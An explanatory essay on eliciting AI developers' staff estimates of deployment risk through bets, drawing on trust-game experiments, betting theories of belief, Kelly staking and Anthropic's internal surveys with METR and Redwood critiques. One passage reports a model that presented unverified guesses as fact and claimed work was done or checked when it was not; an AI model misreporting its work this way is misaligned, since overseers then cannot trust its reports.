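# Using bets to elicit AI developers' staff estimates of deployment risk

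## Why a bet might show what someone believes

Before releasing a new model, an AI developer has to judge the deployment risk, which is the chance that releasing the model or using it inside the company will cause serious harm. The developer can't look this chance up, but some of the people who know most about it are its own staff, who have seen the test results and know how well the safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to block dangerous use) have held up. Some developers already question their staff in unpaid surveys. Another way is to offer them a bet. An employee puts money on whether the release will lead to a particular harm, and someone else infers from the amount how likely the employee thinks that harm is.

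A bet might show what an employee believes because a bad bet loses them money, whereas an opinion is free to give and they may have reasons to distort it slightly. It is harder to tell whether the amount of money tracks the belief. Much of what experimenters know about this comes from work on trust between strangers.

### Trust as a wager

In the sociologist Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition, we call someone trustworthy when we think the probability that they will act to our benefit, or at least not to our harm, is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation with ...". This is a subjective probability, meaning how likely a particular person thinks an event is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Two people with different information can hold different subjective probabilities about the same stranger without either having made a mistake.

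Under this definition, one might measure someone's trust by offering them a transaction with a fixed possible gain, which they receive only if the other party behaves well, and seeing how much they will risk on it. The amount should range from very little, if they think good behaviour very unlikely, to nearly the full value of the gain, if they think it almost certain. Such an offer is a one-sided bet, because the person can bet only on good behaviour. The money they risk is the stake, and the fixed sum they receive if they win is the prize.

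The standard laboratory version, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, is a little looser, because the gain depends on the other player's generosity. One player receives $10 and may send any part of it to an anonymous partner. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the partner returns as much or as little as they like. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* stresses that the procedure hid everyone's decisions completely, so nobody could send money to protect a reputation. A partner who cares only about money keeps everything, and a sender who foresees this sends nothing. Yet 30 of the 32 senders sent something, $5.16 on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). From the standpoint of rational choice, Berg and colleagues wrote, "subjects who sent money must have believed their expected return would be positive".

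That sentence infers a belief from a stake, and later experimenters checked this kind of inference by asking senders what they believed. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, ran a similar game with 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States. Each sender received 100 currency units, worth $100 in the American sessions, though only a few randomly chosen players collected their winnings. Of the 159 who sent money, 36% expected to get back more than they sent and 26% expected to break even. The other 38%, about 60 people, expected a loss, so an observer who assumed that nobody stakes money on a losing deal would have misjudged what they believed.

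Kindness explains part of the gap. In a companion game the recipient could return nothing, and the students still gave away 24 units on average, against the 45 that senders risked when a return was possible. Expectations did matter: they accounted for most of the variation in how much people sent. So the stakes carried real information about belief, with a second motive mixed in. (The students earned nothing for accurate expectations, so the 38% rests on what they wrote down for free.)

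A different experiment found that people bet less readily than their beliefs warranted. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered students a choice between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid $15 for a good outcome and $8 for a bad one. A person who cares only about the average payoff should take the gamble whenever the chance of the good outcome exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. They asked each student for the lowest chance of the good outcome at which they would take the gamble. The average answer was 37% when a draw of marbles from an urn decided the outcome, and 32% when the draw also decided a passive second player's payoff. The average rose to 54% when another student decided the outcome and could gain by choosing the bad one.

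The groups were small, with 25 to 31 decision-makers each, but *Betrayal Aversion*, a follow-up in six countries by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, reported similar results. People seem to dislike being let down by another person, apart from losing the money. A student who demands 54% but believes that half of all strangers are trustworthy would therefore refuse the gamble. An observer who applied the 29% rule would conclude that the student thought strangers were far less trustworthy than the student actually does.

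### Is trust only a probability?

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, raise a more basic objection to Gambetta's definition. They argue that the probability is derived from other beliefs, and that discarding those beliefs loses most of what matters. In their model, the degree of trust in someone is the product of three judgements: that the person has the opportunity to do the task, is able to do it, and will do it. A fully trusted person facing an impossible task can therefore get the same overall probability as an untrusted person facing an easy one. The two cases may still lead to different decisions, and they certainly call for different remedies. The first requires changing the circumstances, while the second requires influencing the person or finding someone else. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that people may set a limit on the damage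 they will accept, and will then refuse a gamble that exceeds it however good the odds.

Castelfranchi and Falcone grant that trust implies a subjective probability, and that people draw on it when they decide whether to rely on someone. Their objection therefore doesn't rule out using bets for a reader who wants only that number. But a person's willingness to bet depends on more than the probability, as the experiments above also found. A bet also leaves out the person's reasons. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish trust *in* someone from trust *that* something will happen, which a person can have with no idea of the causes, and a bet can reveal only the second kind.

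### The betting account of belief

The link between bets and degrees of belief is older than the trust experiments. Frank Ramsey in England and Bruno de Finetti in Italy worked it out between the world wars, apparently independently. In de Finetti's version, one player sets the price of a promise to pay $1 if some event happens, and a second player then chooses whether to buy or sell the promise at that price. The first player expects to lose money if the second sells at a price above what the first thinks the promise is worth, or buys at a price below it, so the first player has reason to name the price they think fair. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines believing a proposition to degree *x* as being willing to pay up to £*x* for a bet that pays £1 if the proposition is true, and to sell the same bet for £*x* or more.

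Prices set in this way must also be consistent with each other. Suppose someone prices a $1 promise on an attack at 2 cents and a $1 promise on no attack at 99 cents. An opponent can sell them both for $1.01, pay out $1 whatever happens, and keep the extra cent. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and a person can avoid one only if their prices obey the laws of probability. Prices that obey those laws can still be inaccurate. Someone who priced each promise at 50 cents would avoid the sure loss but could still be very wrong about the chance of an attack.

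Ramsey's method covers people who do not value money in a straight line. Take a gamble that gives the best outcome *b* if the event happens and the worst outcome *w* if it does not, and find the sure outcome *m* that the person likes exactly as well as the gamble. Writing *u* for how much the person values each outcome, their probability for the event is

*p* = (*u*(*m*) − *u*(*w*)) / (*u*(*b*) − *u*(*w*)).

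If someone values every dollar equally and finds a sure $20 as good as a gamble that pays $1,000 or nothing, the formula puts their probability of winning at *p* = 20/1,000, or 2%. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's equation for the lowest acceptable chance has the same form, and betrayal affects it by lowering *u*(*w*). An observer can therefore infer a belief from the formula only if they already know how much the person values each outcome, including for reasons unrelated to the prize. Ramsey also noted that offering a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure, much as introducing a charge to measure an electric field disturbs the field.

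A one-sided bet also lacks the incentive for honest pricing in de Finetti's game, where the person who names a price must be willing to buy or sell at it. An employee who may buy a bet but never has to sell one can name a low price and risk only missing a bargain. The payment rule determines how far the stake then falls below the employee's belief.

### Honest answers and accurate ones

Economists call a payment rule incentive-compatible if a person does best under it by reporting what they believe. Bohnet and Zeckhauser used such a rule in their experiment, adapted to measure preferences instead of beliefs. In the marble version, students stated the lowest chance of the good outcome at which they would take a gamble over a sure $10. The true chance was fixed beforehand, at 29 white marbles in an urn of 100, and taped to the blackboard in a sealed envelope. Students whose minimum was higher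 than the number in the envelope got the $10, and everyone else got the gamble. A student's answer determined whether they gambled but did not affect the odds. Overstating their minimum could therefore make them miss a gamble they wanted, and understating it could commit them to one they did not want. Bohnet and Zeckhauser note that the honest answer is strictly best only for a student who thinks the hidden number might be close to their minimum, while for anyone else some other answers are just as good.

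Even a perfect rule of this kind secures only honest reports, which may still be poorly calibrated. Estimates are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Suppose an employee considers 200 possible incidents over several years, sincerely gives each a 2% chance, and 12 of them happen. If the estimates had been well calibrated, about four would have happened, so the employee honestly understated the risk by a factor of three. A colleague who privately believed 1% but copied 6% from an outside forecaster would have misreported every belief and still been almost perfectly calibrated, since 12 of 200 is 6%. Payment might also make people think harder, which could improve their calibration, but that is a separate effect and needs separate evidence.

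### From strangers to AI models

In the AI case, the employee is the one who trusts or distrusts the model and its safeguards. Senders in the investment game stake more when they trust their partner more, but an employee who bets that a release will lead to an attack stakes more when they trust the safeguards less, and wins when those safeguards fail. A developer could instead offer the opposite bet, a ticket that pays $1,000 if no attack occurs, which an employee who thinks an attack 2% likely would value at about $980. The two bets are arithmetically equivalent, but employees may feel differently about them, since betting on an attack means profiting from the failure of their colleagues' work.

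Castelfranchi and Falcone's point about lost reasons also applies to bets. One employee might see a 40% chance that capable attackers will try to use the model and a 5% chance that the safeguards then fail. Another might see a 4% chance of such an attempt and a 50% chance that the safeguards then fail. Both estimate a 2% chance that an attack succeeds, so, other things equal, they will stake the same amount. Only the second believes that the company is about to release a model with weak safeguards, which its managers would badly want to know.

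How to interpret a stake also depends on the kind of risk being forecast. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with a model's help, so a forecast of it depends heavily on how many outsiders want to do harm, how skilled they are, and what other tools they have. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. A forecast of it depends more on the model's own dispositions, and an employee's experience with attackers is less useful.

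Developers also ask about capability thresholds, such as whether a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. These thresholds serve as stand-ins for risk, and a company can test for them before release. But an employee might be 90% sure that a model has crossed such a threshold and still think there is only a 1% chance of a resulting attack within the year, because few people would attempt one and the safeguards would stop most of those who did. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 90% as a probability of catastrophe, or to take a low probability of attack as proof that the model lacks the capability.

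### A 2% belief and a $1,000 prize

A single question about misuse is enough to compare the sizes of the possible distortions. In this example, a bet pays $1,000 if a named outside panel finds, within 12 months of release, that the model materially helped an attack causing over $100 million in damage, and nothing otherwise. To an employee who believes the chance of this is 2%, the bet is worth $20 on average. Each dollar staked then corresponds to a tenth of a percentage point of risk. If the employee stakes $10 instead of $20, for whatever reason, they appear to believe the risk is 1%.

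The 2% is the employee's probability that the panel will find that such an attack happened. If the employee thinks the panel would recognise only half of such attacks and would never wrongly blame the model, their probability for the attack itself is 4%. A bet's resolution is the decision, under criteria fixed in advance, on whether the event happened. People bet on that decision even when their employer cares about the attack itself.

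Between what the employee knows and a figure that the developer might publish, several things have to go right:

1. The employee weighs the evidence about the model and arrives at 2%. Overconfidence, or a wish to see the release succeed, can bend the belief before any money is on the table.
2. The employee chooses a stake. The payment rule matters here, and so do their wealth, their shares in the company, their doubts about the panel and their worries about what a manager would make of a large bet on disaster.
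3. An analyst converts the stake into a probability, which requires assumptions about everything in the previous step that the analyst cannot see.
4. The developer combines the answers of many employees and decides which figure to publish, and about which staff.
5. Managers, or regulators, act on the figure. If a high number leads them to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards, the attack becomes less likely, and an employee who foresaw this would have staked less than $20 from the start.

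## What AI developers now ask their staff about risk

The simplest alternative to a bet is to ask employees what they think without paying them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done this and published some of the results, so its surveys provide a baseline for judging betting. They don't show how OpenAI or Google DeepMind question their own staff. Anthropic's main question was also about a capability threshold rather than the chance that a release would hurt anyone.

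### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. A model that could do this might speed up AI development so much that Anthropic's methods of assessing risk could not keep up. The company also treated reaching this threshold as an early sign of wider autonomy, which matters for both misuse and loss of control. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make the case that it had found the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

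Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a public account of how the company tested the model, reports that most of its automated tests had become too easy. On one task, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 427 times faster; Anthropic equated a 300-fold gain with 40 hours of expert work. The model did this with experimental scaffolding, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools and organises long tasks. Because automated tests could no longer settle the question of risk, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

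Anthropic asked 16 employees whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own field. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two believed the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given answers that were hard to reconcile, such as rating the model a likely replacement while doubting that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it published the result as 0 of 16.

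Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as a precaution. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time the company included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles. But it had not fixed in advance how many yes answers would change the decision. It expected only that a model over the threshold would receive "many". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision, could therefore interpret three or five yes answers either way.

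### METR's review

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again relied mainly on the survey's 16 answers, this time to support a larger claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the argument and received the survey questions privately. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not establish the claim.

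One of METR's most serious objections was that the answer options were too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who all believed 1% would have produced the same published result as fifteen who all believed 40%. On a bet with a $1,000 prize, that option covers every stake from nothing to just under $500. Even a badly distorted stake might separate an employee who believes 2% from one who believes 40%. METR suggested adding an option for "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage. Either change would recover much of the lost detail without anyone staking money.

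METR also thought the form might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Its title named the safety level at issue, its opening line described the survey as a main input to the decision, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated this a minor problem and recommended more neutral wording.

Employees may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form, but METR, which saw only summaries of the exchanges, had no reason to think that strong pressure occurred. Anthropic's choice of whom to contact is harder to excuse, because it checked only the five answers that implied high risk and not the other eleven. Some of those eleven respondents may also have misread the threshold, as harder to meet than Anthropic intended, and the company would not have found out.

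One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as a no, which METR (2026) criticised in its original review. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Sixteen people is also a small sample, although METR treated this as another minor issue. If one in six of all technical staff would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time, and Anthropic did not sample at random.

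A bigger sample would not help if most employees make the same mistake. Running randomised trials of how AI tools affect software developers' productivity made METR doubt that people give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work. It especially doubted their guesses at the best a model could do when they had spent little time with that model. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspected that they had in mind its earlier findings of a gap between perceived and actual gains. If so, some of the difference between groups came from what people had read about surveys like this one.

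Two further objections would apply even to perfectly calibrated answers. First, AI could dramatically speed up its own development without entirely replacing researchers, for instance by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, such as biology, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted to see the argument.

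METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. On the original report's evidence alone, METR wrote, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, then, but that is little reason to trust the survey. (METR worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing.)

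METR's recommendations did not include paying respondents. In its account of the survey, Anthropic described no reward for accuracy and no plan to score the answers later. Some companies have run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on matters such as project deadlines, but forecasts about deadlines are much easier to score than forecasts about catastrophes.

### Mythos Preview and the fourfold gain

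Anthropic repeated the exercise in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that one of 18 participants thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had in February, but it held no such discussions this time.

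Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people (31%) gave a worrying answer about Opus 4.6, and 5 of 18 (28%) gave one about Mythos Preview. The answer options differed slightly, and Mythos Preview was much more capable. But in the headline results, the number of worrying answers rose from zero to five. The follow-up conversations produced that rise, since the first answers had barely changed.

By then Anthropic relied less on the survey. The main reason Anthropic gave for concluding that the model had not reached the threshold was that its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was done. The threshold had also changed, from replacing an entry-level researcher to replacing the whole research staff or roughly doubling the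 pace of AI progress.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than they would be without AI help. The answers varied widely and averaged about four times. Anthropic took the figure seriously but said it did not imply a doubling of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times larger.

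In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research found this hard to interpret, mainly because nobody outside Anthropic knew what "productive" meant. It could mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its staff lost all AI assistance but could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The second could be true even if the first was far from true, since people with a fast assistant take on many low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

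Redwood's own guess for the first kind of gain, offered with low confidence, was about 1.55 times. To see why the difference matters, let *s* be the factor by which AI speeds up staff in that sense. Redwood Research assumes that better algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, and that algorithmic research speeds up by *s* to the power of 0.55. Overall progress then speeds up by

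2/3 × *s*^0.55 + 1/3.

An *s* of 4 gives about 1.75, close to the doubling that Anthropic regarded as dangerous, while 1.55 gives about 1.2. A doubling requires an *s* of 5.3 on this formula, far below the 40 or so that Anthropic's estimate would imply if both measured the same thing. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

Even if all the respondents were honest, they may have understood the questions differently. Paying them would not by itself fix that. A bet requires wording precise enough to settle who has won, but a survey could be worded just as precisely.

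Redwood still thought a careful survey of employees was probably among the best ways to measure the speed-up, and asked Anthropic to publish the questions and how long people spent on them. Ideally an outside body would run the survey. Redwood also preferred the views of people who understood the definitions and were interested in forecasting, even if they were unrepresentative, whereas METR had asked for a larger sample. The right choice depends on whether a developer wants its best estimate of the risk or a fair picture of what its staff believe.

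### After June 2026

The next major release, in June 2026, was a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic again relied on its day-today experience with the model, this time supported by a sample of 886 internal uses. In 41 of them the model had presented an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it was not. Anthropic also relied on the trend in test scores and on unpublished internal measures of research speed. Its summary of these reasons does not mention a staff survey, though the unpublished measures may include one.

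Such records have an advantage over opinions because a second person can read the transcript and disagree. Someone still has to judge how much 41 unverified guesses matter, and Anthropic depended on a few senior people for that.

AI models now supply some of the judgements too. Anthropic used Claude to find the failures in June and had people choose which to publish. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much AI research AI systems perform. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

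Staff surveys are still used, however. Between August and October, METR, an outside organisation, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's evidence included employee surveys and interviews with about 15 staff, alongside test scores, staffing figures and data on computing power. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, although different analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

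The public could see little of that evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of what the evaluators found informative, to keep it from competitors. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

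Both statements can be true, but the public one sounds more certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders would face the same difficulty if a developer collected stakes from its staff and published only a rounded conclusion.

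### Staff who speak in public

Some employees volunteer views that sound far more alarming than the survey results. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two colleagues who remained at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

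Hubinger's 10% estimate covers every AI system that anyone may build in ten years, so it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Spread evenly, the estimate comes to about 1% a year across all developers and models, so someone could hold this view and still put the risk from a single release far below 1%. The risk may also be concentrated in later years, when models are more capable.

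Even when questions about extinction are simple, people's estimates change with the wording. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified that humanity had lost control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second number should be no higher than the first. Anyone who priced bets that way could be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

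Other statements give no probability. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. A person might sign because they thought disaster was likely, or because they thought it unlikely but still wanted a way to slow development. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, some of them outside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted stricter safety requirements, and Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

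These reports are good evidence that some employees, including people with direct knowledge of the models, are seriously worried, but they cannot show how common that worry is. For example, if 100 of a company's 1,000 employees put some risk at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%, the average estimate is 2.9%. If a quarter of the worried employees speak publicly but only one in a hundred of the rest do, the public hears from 25 worried employees and 9 calm ones. Their average estimate is about 15%, roughly five times the average for all staff, even though nobody has exaggerated.

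Estimates of staff concern can also be too low. Worried employees may keep quiet to protect their careers, or resign, as Coxon did, and so be missing from any later survey of current staff. An analyst can't correct for this without knowing how employees' willingness to speak varies with their beliefs, which public statements don't show.

A developer could largely avoid the problem by asking a random sample of its staff one question and publishing how many declined to answer. If betting were voluntary, the problem would return, because there would be no stake to interpret for employees who chose not to bet.

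## What the size of a stake reveals

Suppose a developer replaces its survey with the $1,000 bet on an attack, sold to employees as a ticket. An analyst can calculate a probability from an employee's stake with one line of algebra. The formula depends on the terms of the bet and holds only if the employee is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff.

### From dollars to a percentage

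Call the stake *s*, the prize *G* and the employee's probability *p*. If the prize includes the stake, as when someone buys a ticket and later exchanges it for $1,000, the employee pays *s* for certain and receives *G* with probability *p*. The average profit is *pG* − *s*. The most a risk-neutral employee will pay is therefore

*s* = *pG*, which gives *p* = *s*/*G*.

Under other terms, a winner gets the stake back and receives *G* on top. The employee then gains *G* with probability *p* and loses *s* with probability 1 − *p*. The bet breaks even when *pG* = (1 − *p*)*s*, so

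*p* = *s*/(*s* + *G*).

A $500 stake against $1,000 means a probability of 50% under the first formula and 33% under the second. The choice of formula matters little for rare events but a lot for likely ones. Someone who thinks an event has a 2% chance of happening would pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if it does, or $20.41 if winners also got their stake back. An employee who is 98% sure that no attack will happen would pay up to $980 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if none does, but would risk up to $49,000 to win $1,000 on top of the stake.

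Both formulas concern the most an employee would pay, which is usually more than they will offer. If the company asks for a stake and accepts any offer, an employee who puts the probability at 2% expects an average profit of $20 − *s*, and does best by offering one cent.

Suppose an employee thinks a deployment has a 2% chance of causing an incident, so a ticket that pays $1,000 if one occurs is worth $20 to them on average. The company will sell the ticket for whatever the employee offers, as long as the offer meets a secret minimum price, which the employee thinks is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. An offer of *s* succeeds with probability *s*/40 and then earns $20 − *s* on average. The expected profit, *s*(20 − *s*)/40, is highest at $10, so an employee who offers that amount appears to believe the chance is 1%. A colleague with the same belief who expects a minimum between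 $15 and $40 should offer $17.50 and will appear to believe it is 1.75%. The analyst can't correct for this without knowing what each of them guessed about the minimum. Some payment rules remove the reason to bid low by charging a price that doesn't depend on the employee's answer.

### Buying prices and selling prices

The company could avoid haggling by posting a price of $10 and letting people accept or refuse. A risk-neutral employee who buys must believe the chance is at least 1%, but could believe it is 2% or 60%. A refusal is harder to interpret, because it might come from someone who thinks the chance is below 1%, someone who believes it is 2% but dislikes gambling, or someone who finds it distasteful to profit from an attack.

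De Finetti's game avoids this problem by making the person who names a price either buy or sell at it. The statistician Peter Walley dropped the assumption that everyone has such a price. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* summarises Walley's theory, in which a person has a highest acceptable buying price and a lowest acceptable selling price, and the two may differ. If they are equal, that price is de Finetti's fair price. For a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, the buying and selling prices are called the event's lower and upper probabilities.

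Suppose an employee would buy the $1,000 attack ticket for up to $10 and sell it for $60 or more. Their lower probability is 1% and their upper probability is 6%. At prices in between, they would neither buy nor sell.

A company can find both numbers without asking anyone to sell. Someone who sells an attack ticket for $60 keeps the $60 if there is no attack and is $940 worse off if there is one. Buying a safety ticket for $940 has the same results. The employee's highest buying prices are therefore $10 for the attack ticket and $940 for the safety ticket. These add up to $950, and the $50 shortfall from $1,000 is the gap of five percentage points. If the sum exceeded $1,000, the company could sell the employee a Dutch book. A company that offered only the attack ticket would see the $10 and record a belief of 1%, even though the employee would refuse to bet against an attack at odds implying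 5%.

An employee who has a precise probability and cares only about the average payoff should find at least one side of any bet acceptable, because an average loss of $5 on one side is an average gain of $5 on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives several reasons to doubt that people are, or should be, like this. One is that the evidence may be too thin to support any particular number. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and it seems reasonable to refuse to bet on it whatever the odds. An employee may refuse both sides of a bet on a kind of attack that has never happened for much the same reason.

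People also tend to avoid unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, as if red were more likely. Yet the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if blue were more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, although some experiments have found the pattern less common than its fame suggests. An employee who dislikes unknown odds will offer less for both the attack ticket and the safety ticket.

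A third possibility is that the employee is suspicious of the offer. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows something that the other person does not. If managers who have seen unpublished test results are selling attack tickets for $10, an employee might sensibly conclude that the tickets are worth less. The offer would then have changed the employee's belief, as Ramsey warned it could.

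Even a pair of prices can leave out something a developer would want to know. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives the example of someone who judges a home win in a football match at least as probable as a draw, and shows that upper and lower probabilities for each result do not preserve that judgement. Similarly, an employee might put the old model's risk and the new model's risk both between 1% and 6%, and so give identical prices for attack tickets on the two models, yet still be sure that the new one is more dangerous. The company could discover this by offering to swap a ticket on the old model for one on the new model.

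### How wealth changes the stake

A company could fix the odds instead of the prize and let employees decide how much to bet. A risk-neutral person would bet everything they can when they think the odds are favourable and nothing when they don't. The size of a stake is informative only because people are reluctant to lose too much of their money, and the amount they are willing to risk depends on how much they have.

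The standard formula comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, who published it in 1956. At odds of *b* to 1, each dollar staked wins *b* dollars, and the winner also gets the stake back. Someone who stakes a fraction *f* of their money ends up with 1 + *bf* times as much if they win and 1 − *f* times as much if they lose. A Kelly bettor chooses *f* to maximise the average logarithm of their wealth,

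*p* log(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which also gives the fastest long-run growth over many repeated bets. The maximum is where *pb*/(1 + *bf*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). Solving for the stake, and then for the belief, gives

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b* and *p* = (1 + *bf*)/(1 + *b*).

An analyst who sees a $100 stake needs to know the bettor's wealth to work out *f*. The table shows the belief that a $100 stake implies for each of four Kelly bettors.

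| Bettor's money | Implied belief at even odds | Implied belief at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 75% | 50.5% |
| $1,000 | 55% | 10.9% |
| $10,000 | 50.5% | 1.99% |
| $1,000,000 | 50.005% | 1.01% |

Odds of 99 to 1 suit a rare attack, because the bet breaks even if the attack has a 1% chance of happening. A Kelly bettor who estimates the chance at 2% would stake about 1.01% of their money. For an employee with $1 million, that is roughly $10,100, and a win would bring in another $1 million. A company is unlikely to sell a bet that large, so it would cap the stake, perhaps at $100. The employee would then stake the full $100 whether their estimate was 1.02%, 2% or 20%, so the stake would show only whether they put the chance above about 1%.

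Yes-or-no answers can still be useful if the company offers the bet at several odds. Bets at 99 to 1, 49 to 1 and 19 to 1 break even at probabilities of 1%, 2% and 5%, so someone who accepts the first and refuses the second probably puts the probability between 1% and 2%. The company should not treat a larger stake as a sign of stronger conviction. A junior colleague with $2,000 who also puts the probability at 2% would stake about $20, one-fifth of what the millionaire stakes under the cap.

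A developer knows its employees' salaries, but not their savings, mortgages or family wealth. Even people who understand Kelly's formula don't always follow it. Many gamblers deliberately stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. If an employee who believes the probability is 2% stakes half the Kelly amount at 99 to 1, the formula gives an estimate of 1.5%. Commenters on *Kelly bet or update*, a post on the forum LessWrong, give further reasons to bet less. When bets take a long time to pay off and money is limited, it is better to make many small bets. Bets that are likely to fail together also call for smaller stakes, and bets on attacks using three successive models might well fail together. The formula also needs correcting if the event would change the employee's wealth, for example through company shares.

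The most someone will pay for the $1,000 ticket depends much less on their wealth, because the prize is fixed and small. Suppose an employee puts the probability at 2% and, like a Kelly bettor, maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. They would pay up to $13.91 if they have $1,000, $19.08 if they have $10,000 and $19.90 if they have $100,000. These prices would make their belief appear to be 1.4%, 1.9% and 2.0%. Ordinary differences in wealth would barely change the price for a well-paid engineer who values money this way.

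### Twenty dollars on an attack or $980 on safety

A company might prefer to sell safety tickets, since few people feel uneasy about profiting when nothing goes wrong. In principle, the analyst can get the same estimate from either kind of ticket, because a $980 safety ticket and a $20 attack ticket, each with a $1,000 payout, both imply a 2% risk of an attack.

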